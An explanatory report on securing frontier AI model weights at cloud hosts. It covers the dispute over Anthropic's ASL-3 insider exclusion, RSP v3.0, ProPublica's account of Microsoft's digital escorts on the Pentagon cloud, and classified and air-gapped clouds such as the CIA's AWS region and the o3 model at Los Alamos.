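Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, applied this concern to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic first published this framework for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023. It tied a model's safeguards to its capabilities, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). By November 2025 some Claude models required the third level, ASL-3, which included a security standard for weights.

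On the day of the Microsoft announcement, Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of that standard. He had sent the company roughly the same argument a month or two earlier. It has five premises:

1. A developer's weights are at most as secure as its hosts. This is the ceiling rule.
2. Anthropic promised to make ASL-3 models "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, and it named corporate espionage teams among those attackers. Habryka took this to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
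3. The weights of ASL-3 models are in many ordinary data centers belonging to those three companies.
4. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having someone alter the entry logs or redirect a new installation of Claude to a different machine.
5. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

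If all five hold, Anthropic had promised to stop an attacker that it probably could not stop.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Habryka inferred the third from the regions in which each cloud company sold Claude. Those sales are good evidence that the companies hold copies of the weights, but weaker evidence of how many sites hold them, since a cloud company can send requests from one region to machines in another. On the fourth, he thought Anthropic was quite unlikely to have its own cameras or tamper-proof entry logs at these sites. He had no inside information about the contracts, which may give Anthropic more oversight than he assumed.

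The second premise depends on the policy's wording, because Anthropic had also listed attackers that ASL-3 did not cover. The last column is partly Habryka's reading and partly an inference from the definitions.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? | Could this describe a host's own espionage team? |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | Yes, in Habryka's view |
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups and terrorists | Yes | No |
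| State programs using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | No |
| State programs aimed specifically at Anthropic | No | Only if a state were behind it |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No | Not in Habryka's view, because a host would not need such an attack |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes, with "robust controls" | Depends on who counts as an insider |
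| Insiders who have such access or can request it for a limited time | No | Depends on who counts as an insider |

Anthropic had added the last row's exclusion on May 14, 2025. It called the people in that row "sophisticated" insiders, and it also excluded state-compromised insiders. If a host's managers and technicians are insiders of this kind, the policy did not promise protection against them, and Habryka's second premise fails.

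Habryka did not expect a theft soon. He put the chance that at least one of the three hosts had an espionage team capable of it at about 50 percent. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 percent. Both numbers are guesses. At a constant 6 percent a year, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years, the length of the new Amazon contract, would be

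1 − 0.94^10 ≈ 46 percent.

Habryka made no such projection, and the annual chance could rise as models become more valuable or fall as protection improves. Max Hodak, who argued with him on Twitter, put the chance near zero, saying that such a theft would be a felony for the executives involved and would permanently damage the company. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for what looked like a smaller gain.

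In a postscript, Habryka guessed that hosting Claude at Microsoft would expose the weights to a wider set of attackers, because he understood that Microsoft's data centers were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's. He gave no evidence for the comparison and said he was really not confident of it.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied publicly that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He agreed that such an exception would have been a violation, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. He added that "eventually, we will do so for ASL-4+", which could mean either that Anthropic would extend the higher protections to every host or that it would start treating some hosts differently.

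Habryka then asked whether the hosts would be unable to extract the weights even with senior executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly in private that the May 2025 exclusion dealt with the concern. This defense was about which attackers the promise covered, whereas Clinton's first reply was about how well Anthropic protected its weights in the cloud.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the RSP at Anthropic, defended the second position in more detail. He thought it natural to treat people with authorized access as a separate group, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company already has its own reasons to keep the group small and well vetted. He cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA's definition of insider threats in support. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives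 would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable.

Karnofsky's main concern at the time was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. For that threat, he thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough and that a host's executives added little danger. Habryka agreed that this was a reasonable priority but objected that readers of the policy would not have known about this priority.

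They then disagreed about how many people Karnofsky's definition covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at the hosts had authorized access to the weights. He expected fewer people to meet the definition outside Anthropic than inside it.

Karnofsky had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights. This was narrower than the policy's definition, which was based on access to systems that process weights. He said he was not sure why Anthropic had worded the policy that way, even after asking colleagues.

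Whether the exclusion helps Anthropic depends on the definition. Under the written definition, it covers a host's technicians and managers who can get access to the machines, so Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment did not apply to them. Under Karnofsky's, it covers only people with permission to access the weights. Most of a host's staff and executives would then be outsiders, and Anthropic would have promised to stop an espionage team made up of them. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he was not personally confident of this. Habryka thought many of them could do it.

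They did not settle whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments. Habryka was about 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would side with him on the meaning of "insider". Karnofsky was unconvinced but said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point. Habryka suggested three remedies, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major hosts, a different word for the excluded group, or at least a clear definition.

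Anthropic and Habryka each have a point about the wording. The written definition of an insider depends on access to systems and does not mention the person's employer, which supports Anthropic. Counting a host's technicians as insiders also makes sense in security work, because they already have the access that an outside attacker needs to gain. But Anthropic listed "internal employees" as an attacker group, and few readers would guess that the exclusion for insiders extended to executives at a competing company. The disagreement matters less for the security of the weights, because Anthropic either never promised to stop a host's privileged staff, as it reads the policy, or made a promise it probably could not keep, as Habryka reads it.

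The exclusion also weakens protection against the attackers ASL-3 still covers. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that cybercrime groups typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If ASL-3 safeguards don't have to stop a dishonest technician, they may also fail to stop a criminal who has taken over a technician's account.

### Whether physical access is enough

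Participants also disagreed about the fifth premise, which concerns technology. Habryka argued that a computer's memory is extremely difficult to protect from someone with unlimited physical access to the machine. He cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which applies confidential computing to running models. Most of the measures in the paper were not yet standard practice in data centers, and he inferred that Anthropic's hosts had not fully implemented them.

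A defender of the cloud companies replied that physical access to a server does not necessarily let someone read its data. Amazon's Nitro System, which its cloud servers run on, gives Amazon personnel no way to read customers' data, even during maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The response was that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that a mildly sophisticated team could probably read the weights on a typical machine while it was processing them.

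These two claims are partly compatible, because a design can stop every administrator who uses Amazon's normal tools and still fail against a team that opens the machine and attaches its own equipment. How strong Habryka's argument is depends on how much time such a team would have and whether anyone would notice. An executive's support would give the team more time and make it less likely to be noticed. The Nitro example applies only to Amazon, and Anthropic has many other hosts.

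Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's work on ASL-3 security concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits defend well against theft over a network, but much less well against someone who has physical access or controls the network equipment that enforces them.

### Version 3 of the policy

Anthropic replaced the RSP with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, three months after the dispute. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

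Anthropic still promises to maintain at least ASL-3 security once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under the old policy, it was also to meet the "ASL-4 security standard" as its models became more capable. This standard was RAND's SL4, which is meant to protect against leading state-sponsored groups. Now Anthropic will adopt such stronger safeguards only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

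The protection Anthropic still promises unconditionally is therefore modest against states. Version 2.2 of the policy, in force during the dispute, excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic from the scope of ASL-3. A foreign intelligence service that wanted Claude's weights would target Anthropic or one of its hosts.

A footnote weakened the old commitment by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. Anthropic may also have been unable to meet the commitment. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that he had come to see how difficult it is to protect weights against the strongest attackers, and that SL5 was not currently possible. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments that Anthropic would not follow. Habryka had argued for years that Anthropic could not secure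 its weights against state-backed hackers and would eventually change the requirement.

Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other areas. One goal is to start research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but that falling short would reflect poorly on the company.

Williams and Freund mention no new definition of an insider and no change in how the policy treats hosts. The changes they describe do not include the revision Karnofsky said he would push for.

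Anthropic would have difficulty keeping several of the promises without the hosts' help, even where it does not present them as depending on hosts. ASL-3 already depends on hosts at rented sites, because they control physical access and the hardware. The old policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which a developer can do only with information from the partner. SL4 would require more of hosts, which would have to install or allow measures such as isolated weight storage. Anthropic can start the research projects on its own, but it would need the hosts' help to apply the results in their buildings.

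Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that those safeguards are more effective and Anthropic can match them at a similar cost. This cost comparison favors companies that own their data centers. If Google installed better protection for its own models, Anthropic might have to buy the same protection from Google and persuade its other hosts to install an equivalent. Any of these hosts could charge so much that the cost would no longer be similar, and the promise would then not apply.

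## Foreign engineers on the Pentagon's Microsoft cloud

Anthropic and Habryka argued about a host's staff without public information on who those people were. In July 2025, the investigative news organization ProPublica published some of that information for one large Microsoft customer, the US Defense Department. It reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, entered the commands that the engineers sent them.

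The case concerns military data rather than model weights, but the Pentagon was in much the same position as a developer that rents its machines. The Pentagon owned the data, but Microsoft chose the people who maintained the systems.

### Why Microsoft used escorts

The Pentagon sorts the data it puts in clouds by impact level. Level 2 covers public and other less sensitive information. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified information, including material that directly supports military operations, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The rules for cloud providers are in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency, issued that January. Anyone could work on Level 2 systems. At Levels 4 and 5, provider staff with access to the systems or the data had to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent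 residents, and at Level 6 they had to be US citizens.

Microsoft had large operations in India, China and the European Union. When it sought the government's cloud business, defense officials asked who would be working "behind the curtain". Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that the officials had brought up hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. He considered this a nonstarter because the labor costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort idea, said it let the company get to market faster.

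Some people objected at the time. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said that Crowley and Tom Keane, then head of Microsoft's cloud platform, had dismissed warnings about the risk. Crowley did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to ProPublica. In June 2016 Microsoft announced that FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, had authorized it to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. The company began using escorts around the same time.

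Government offices already used escorts for on-site repairs. NIST's guidelines allowed foreign or uncleared technicians to do this work if a fully cleared and technically qualified person supervised them. Microsoft applied the practice to remote work, but many of its escorts had the clearance without the technical qualifications.

The Pentagon's rules did little to correct this and in effect accommodated the workforce that hosts already had. DISA required background investigations for host staff at Levels 4 and 5 but exempted commercial hosts from the department's own training and certification standards below Level 6. It said it would be too complex to change how a company with many other customers hires and trains people. Hosts still had to train their security staff under general federal rules.

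### A support request, step by step

ProPublica described how a typical request worked:

1. A Microsoft cloud product needs support, and an engineer in China files a ticket to take on the work.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket, and the two meet on Microsoft Teams.
3. The engineer briefly describes the job, such as updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to find a fault.
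4. The engineer writes the necessary commands and sends them to the escort.
5. The escort copies and pastes them into the federal cloud after limited inspection.

Escorts had the clearance that the more skilled engineers lacked, but they often did not have enough skill to judge the engineers' commands. In January 2025 Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts to Microsoft, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and some technical skills were listed as "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military and still held clearances from their service. Insight Global said that it checked applicants' technical abilities and trained the people it hired.

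One of its escorts told ProPublica that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. The tasks varied so widely that escorts could not learn enough on the job to assess them all.

### Where the check failed

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information. Stopping a harmful command was much harder than restricting what an engineer saw, because the escort had to recognize the command first. Erickson acknowledged that escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, but he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

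The Insight Global escort gave the example of an update that lets an outsider into the network. The escort was sure someone would catch the update eventually but did not know whether they would do so before it caused damage.

Even when their repairs were harmless, foreign engineers learned details of the federal cloud that hackers could exploit, according to people involved in the work. David Mihelcic, DISA's former chief technology officer, considered any visibility into the department's network a huge risk.

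Microsoft had other defenses. The company told ProPublica that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that automated reviews checked code for vulnerabilities, and that requests went through an internal process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed them. Nair considered the remaining risk minimal, partly because audit logs recorded activity. These measures would probably have stopped a crude attack, but outsiders can't tell whether they would have stopped a careful one because Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked. Audit logs help only after a command has run, and only if someone who understands the commands reads them.

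Erickson saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees in other countries. The main concern, though, was what their government could make them do, not their honesty, which has little to do with where they live. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, said that any Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services. Those services could also place a trained agent in one of the jobs.

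The arrangement depended on defining "access" so narrowly that a person could decide what a system would do without having access to it. The Pentagon barred foreigners from accessing sensitive systems, and Microsoft and DISA maintained that the engineers had no direct access because an American entered the commands.

### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Microsoft said that it had disclosed the escort system and that the government had approved it. ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA on February 28, 2025. The 125-page plan mentioned the practice about two-thirds of the way through, in several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access". Under the plan, a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who requested access to the government cloud.

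Microsoft did not mention in the plan that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad, or that some escorts worked for staffing companies rather than for Microsoft. It also did not mention its operations in China. The company told ProPublica that its earlier submissions had contained similar wording, but did not comment on the omissions.

DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had not known about the escorts. He blamed the approval partly on officials not asking "the perfect question", one that spelled out every forbidden arrangement.

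An outside assessor might have asked whether the unscreened personnel could be foreign, but under the government's system the host hires and pays its own assessor. Microsoft used Kratos and demonstrated the escort process to it, though not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether a host had documented its security controls accurately. It did not answer when asked whether its staff knew that the personnel could be foreign, and it denied that clients could buy a favorable result.

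The Insight Global escort had raised concerns with Microsoft over several years, most recently in April 2025. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and several members of Congress in 2024. His complaint reached DISA's inspector general, who interviewed him and three other people, closed the case that August and referred the matter to DISA's management.

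A year later, a DISA spokesperson asked more than three dozen colleagues about digital escorts, and none had heard of them, according to ProPublica. DISA confirmed the practice only after Microsoft told the reporter which document to search. Job advertisements and Microsoft patents had also mentioned escorts.

Much of the information about the daily work comes from a few people, some of them anonymous. The central facts are better established, because Microsoft and DISA both confirmed that the system existed and ProPublica had a copy of the plan.

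### The civilian cloud

Microsoft used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which holds sensitive unclassified data for civilian agencies. ProPublica found that its users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for criminal and civil investigations and lawsuits. Microsoft confirmed that foreign engineers had worked on this cloud under escort, and said it had described the arrangement to FedRAMP. It declined to say whether its documents had mentioned China.

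FedRAMP had classed this cloud as suitable for data whose loss would cause serious harm, but not severe or catastrophic harm. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, warned that a foreign service could use what it learned there to reach more sensitive systems.

### The response

Within three days of ProPublica's first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. It soon announced similar steps for the government's civilian cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access the department's systems.

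The Pentagon was less strict in practice. Microsoft engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere also worked on its cloud. In August the department told ProPublica that foreign support under escort might be an acceptable risk, depending on the engineer's country, if the engineer could only view the system. Limiting engineers to viewing would have changed little, since those in China had not entered commands themselves.

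The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern later that month over a "breach of trust", ProPublica reported. The letter was milder than a cure notice, which can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit of the escort program and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had harmed national security, including by inserting anything into the code.

In September the Pentagon changed its rules for cloud hosts. According to ProPublica, only people from "non-adversarial countries" could work on its cloud systems, and escorts had to be technically qualified in the technology they were giving access to. Logs had to identify the escort and the person being escorted, their countries of origin, the commands run and the settings changed. These rules directly addressed the skills gap, but they also explicitly allowed some foreign support, whereas the January guide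 had barred foreigners from access at Levels 4 and 5.

Congress then added a ban to the annual defense law, which the president signed on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) explains that citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern may not maintain, administer or use the Pentagon's cloud systems, or receive information from them. The ban applies even when an American supervises the work. The law also requires the Pentagon to review its existing cloud contracts for violations.

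The ban also covers indirect access. A September draft, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), defined this as obtaining information about technical details such as a system's configuration, network architecture, security controls or access logs. Under that definition, an engineer in China could not receive much of the information needed to diagnose a fault.

Hosts were still adapting in August 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a blog post for cloud companies, noted that a newer version of the Pentagon's guide had expanded the questions about personnel and access. It recommended that hosts plan a gradual transition because they did not fully control background investigations and clearances.

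There is no public evidence that any of the engineers stole data or inserted malicious code. In a July 2026 podcast, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. Coker wondered whether the escort system might explain some past attacks but offered no evidence. The federal board that investigated Chinese hackers' 2023 theft of about 60,000 State Department emails blamed Microsoft's security lapses and did not mention escorts in its report. The lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring, because many of the escorts could not have recognized one.

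### Questions for a host

Microsoft used this staffing model for about nine years, then took its engineers in China off the Pentagon's cloud within days of the first report. The arrangement lasted because it saved money and because the officials who could have objected did not know about it. Removing the engineers could not erase what they had learned or remove any code they might have left behind.

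A developer could find out just as late. Escorts' routine jobs included updating a firewall. Anthropic relies on limits on outgoing data to protect its weights, and those limits are also network settings, so a harmful change to them could look like ordinary maintenance. An engineer might also need only a short command to expose a key that decrypts the weights. The Pentagon's citizenship rules don't automatically cover ordinary commercial machines, so a developer renting those machines has to write any such limits into its contract.

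The questions below are inferences from the escort case and from the Pentagon's rules.

| Question for the host | Evidence to request | What the evidence can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Who can administer the machines, or write commands that someone else enters? | A list of roles and headcounts, including subcontractors | What the host has committed itself to, but not that the list is complete |
| In which countries do these people work, and what citizenships do they hold? | Both facts for each role, with notice of changes | Which governments could put pressure on them, if the records are accurate |
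| Who employs and screens them? | Screening rules and an audit of a sample of files | That the host followed its procedure, but not that a person is loyal |
| Can the person approving a command understand it? | Required qualifications, and unannounced tests | How well approvers did on those tests |
| What do the logs record, and who reads them? | A continuous copy that the host cannot alter | What happened through channels that the host logs |
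| What can support staff learn about the system? | Samples of the tickets, error reports and diagrams they receive | What the host normally shares, but not what someone copies from a screen |
| What happens when the contract ends? | Logs, and proof that the host destroyed the encryption keys | That copies encrypted with those keys are unreadable, unless someone kept a key |

The wording of the first two questions matters because a host can give a true answer that omits the important part. Microsoft's sentence about unscreened personnel may have been accurate. When ProPublica asked other hosts about support from China, Amazon said it used no personnel there for federal contracts, and Oracle said it used no Chinese support for federal customers. Neither answer covers engineers in other countries. Google answered more broadly, saying that staff supporting its sensitive government systems met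 US requirements for location, citizenship and clearance.

Access rules need to address location and citizenship separately. GovWin describes the December law as a ban based on citizenship, which would not cover an American living in Beijing, even though Chinese authorities could pressure that person too.

Tests provide better evidence than descriptions, but a developer needs quite a few of them. It could agree with the host that a trusted engineer would occasionally send approvers a harmless command that they ought to reject. Suppose that approvers miss one bad command in ten, and that each test is independent. They would still pass ten tests in a row with a probability of

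0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent.

The developer would need 29 passes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate was below one in ten. That estimate would apply only to commands about as easy to spot as those in the tests, and a skilled attacker would write less obvious ones.

Official approval can't replace these checks. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* reported that FedRAMP's reviewers were not confident they could assess another Microsoft government cloud, GCC High, because the company had not documented the system's security in enough detail. FedRAMP authorized it anyway, with a warning to agencies considering it.

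The contract can make the host's answers binding, require the host to report changes, and let the developer refuse new support locations. The Pentagon now expects something similar of its own cloud users. GovWin's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors* describes a July 2025 directive that requires those users to make sure their contracts set out what they and the host expect of each other.

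## Classified and sovereign clouds

The Pentagon's digital escorts worked on systems for sensitive but unclassified data. For classified data, US agencies have since 2013 been buying stricter commercial clouds, which run on separate machines with cleared staff and no other customers. Several are air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the outside world. An AI developer that wants top-level protection for its weights could in principle ask a host for the same arrangement.

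### Amazon's cloud for the CIA

The CIA first asked companies for bids in mid-2012, rather than build a data center itself, because "we needed to buy innovation", a former intelligence official said in *The Details About the CIA's Deal With Amazon*. In early 2013 the agency chose Amazon's cloud division, AWS, over IBM and a third bidder. The contract was worth up to $600 million and could last up to ten years. *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013) reports that IBM protested and that the Government Accountability Office, which reviews such disputes, partly agreed. Amazon won the resulting court case in October 2013.

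The CIA's Amazon cloud was online by August 4, 2014, according to an anonymous source cited in *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online* (Sverdlik, 2014). That was about 19 months after Amazon won the bid and ten months after the court ruling. Brancucci and colleagues allow at least as long for an ordinary US data center, although the size of the CIA's cloud is not public.

AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* (2015) reports that, according to a CIA official, the agency gave Amazon only concrete pads and power. AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017) describes what Amazon built there as essentially a copy of its public cloud, in a highly secured environment reserved for the 17 US intelligence agencies. The customer thus chose the site and the host supplied the facility, whereas a developer that rents compute usually leaves both to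 the host.

Amazon also had to hire more than 100 IT professionals with top secret clearances, according to *Amazon wins case for $600 million CIA contract* (2013). This figure comes from a single news report, but the order of magnitude is plausible. Experts cited in the article expected the cloud to hold the CIA's least sensitive and most commonly used information, with a higher tier of security for the rest.

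Critics in the industry said the CIA had put all its eggs in one basket by placing so many agencies on one company's cloud. But Jason Hess, who managed cloud security for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argued in Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) that one set of infrastructure is easier to protect because it is less complex than many older data centers. A developer choosing between one host and several faces the same trade-off.

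Amazon now calls its first classified region (a group of data centers run as a unit) Top Secret-East. In November 2017 it opened the Secret Region, which AWS also describes as air-gapped. Amazon has since added a western counterpart to each. The government regions are physically and logically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*.

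Amazon is no longer the only company that runs isolated cloud regions for the US government. Microsoft announced Azure Government Secret a month before Amazon's Secret Region (Firstpost, *Amazon Web Services announces a new Secret Region*). The CIA later replaced its single-company approach with a contract for several cloud vendors, and Google confirmed to Bloomberg Government that it had won a place. Oracle says it operates ten regions for the US government and its customers, including some for Top Secret work (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

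### What the authorization levels require

A cloud company needs government authorization before it can hold government data. FedRAMP has Low, Moderate and High baselines, which are lists of required security controls. The High baseline does not cover classified information. The Pentagon adds its own controls to the High baseline for Impact Level 5, which includes unclassified national security systems, and for Impact Level 6, which covers Secret data. Microsoft counts ten extra controls at Level 5.

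The table combines DISA's January 2025 guide for cloud providers with the citizenship rules described in the previous section.

| Authorization | Who may share the cloud | Buildings and machines | Host's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High alone | Anyone, including the public | Entry by job role, entry records, escorts for visitors | No citizenship rule from the Pentagon |
| Impact Level 5 | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | A site under exclusive US jurisdiction | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents |
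| Impact Level 6 | Federal agencies and contractors on Secret networks | As Level 5, plus infrastructure separate from the host's other clouds, in a cleared facility | US citizens |

The most important difference for weight security is between Levels 5 and 6. Microsoft describes Level 5 as requiring physical separation from customers outside the federal government. Under DISA's 2025 guide, logical separation is enough, meaning that software keeps the customers apart. At Level 6 the host has to dedicate the whole infrastructure, including its administrative systems. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists a Level 5 authorization, so a Google customer at that level may have less physical separation than one in Amazon's Secret Region, which has Level 6.

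DISA also says a government-only cloud inside a commercial data center can count as "virtually on-premises". The host puts the equipment in its own cage, room or locked cabinets. An automated system checks a token or a biometric trait, such as a fingerprint, at the door and records everyone who enters and leaves. The host monitors the outside of the space with cameras and intrusion alarms. DISA highly recommends that the Pentagon operate its own cameras and motion detectors inside to see all physical activity there, authorized or not. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had any such cameras at its hosts' sites, but the Pentagon's guide shows that a customer can at least ask for them.

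None of these authorizations corresponds neatly to a RAND security level. Level 6 resembles SL5 in its separate infrastructure but differs in its suppliers and network connections. SL5 calls for strict limits on hardware suppliers, whereas DISA expects a Level 6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the host's commercial one. The two clouds therefore probably share many suppliers and software flaws. A Level 6 cloud also connects to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret communications, or to other approved circuits. Many agencies and contractors use SIPRNet, so an attacker who compromised one of them would already be inside the air gap.

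The Pentagon's guide covers information only up to the Secret level. Officials also refer to Impact Level 7 networks, presumably for more highly classified work, but the guide sets no public requirements for them.

A developer can't simply order a Level 6 cloud for its own commercial use. DISA explains that the building needs a facility clearance, which requires a government contract, so a host without a cleared building can't get the authorization before winning the contract. AWS now sells cleared companies access to its Secret cloud, including for AI work, so some of them don't need to build their own. But the customers DISA lists for Level 6 do government work, and using an air-gapped cloud to serve a chatbot to the public would defeat the purpose of the air gap.

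### Frontier models inside classified networks

AI developers have nevertheless put copies of their models in these environments. By December 2024 Anthropic was among the companies working with AWS partly because it could deploy software in air-gapped settings, according to Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'* (2024). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said the department had been "solely reliant on one model", referring to Anthropic's.

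That reliance ended because of a dispute over how Claude could be used, not over security. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon refused, and in early 2026 it designated the company a supply chain risk. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS to deploy AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). Edwards lists Oracle as an eighth company.

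Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that users of Maven, a military data system run by Palantir, now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

The switch shows that the Pentagon can change developers without giving up its classified networks. A developer whose model runs behind someone else's air gap can't watch for misuse or cut a customer off itself, so it has to rely on the contract and on people with security clearances inside. It is not publicly known whether anyone has destroyed the copies of Claude that the Pentagon no longer uses, or who would verify their destruction.

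### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. OpenAI said in January 2025, in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. That May, OpenAI staff brought the weights of its o3 model to the site in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

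Los Alamos National Laboratory first used Venado for a wide range of science. It then moved the machine to a classified network for weapons research and was running o3 there by August 28 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers at Los Alamos share Venado with researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Vox describes Los Alamos's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so presumably any newer model would also have to be delivered by hand.

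The laboratory, which the contractor Triad National Security manages for the Department of Energy, physically controls these weights. OpenAI's influence comes from its agreement. The company told the Albuquerque Journal that there would be "careful and selective review of use cases" and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The terms on copying, inspecting or returning the weights are not public.

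The briefcase story warrants some skepticism. The laboratory's own announcement confirms the model, the machine and the network, but the evidence for the armed delivery is Vox's account. A commenter on *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* expected most of the relevant information to be classified, and asked why officials had chosen to make this part public.

Even if every detail is right, the arrangement did little for the security of o3 as a whole. OpenAI was also selling access to its models through Microsoft's commercial cloud, so the ceiling rule still applied, and an attacker had no reason to start with a nuclear weapons laboratory. The isolation mainly protected the laboratory's own secrets, which users were typing into the model. To protect the weights, a developer would have to keep every copy in similarly isolated facilities.

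### How much capacity is there?

Venado is also small by the standards of AI developers. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip, and 920 ordinary processors with no AI chip attached. Colossus 1, the Memphis site that Anthropic rents, has about 86 times as many AI chips. Venado had enough chips to run o3 for three laboratories, but training a frontier model takes far more.

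On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI infrastructure for the US government (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025). That is more than 80 times the maximum value of the original CIA contract. Amazon says the project will add nearly 1.3 GW to its Top Secret and Secret regions and to GovCloud, which holds unclassified data. It expected to break ground in 2026.

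The table lists these plans alongside commercial sites from earlier sections. Venado's power figure is an estimate that assumes one kilowatt per Grace Hopper chip and excludes cooling.

| Site or program | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | About 2.6 MW | Classified research at three laboratories |
| Colossus 1 | More than 300 MW | SpaceXAI's training, then Anthropic's customer service |
| Nscale campus | 460 MW | Reported contract with Anthropic |
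| Amazon's government expansion | Nearly 1,300 MW in total | Classified and unclassified government work |
| Amazon's agreement with Anthropic | Up to 5,000 MW in total | Training and running Claude |

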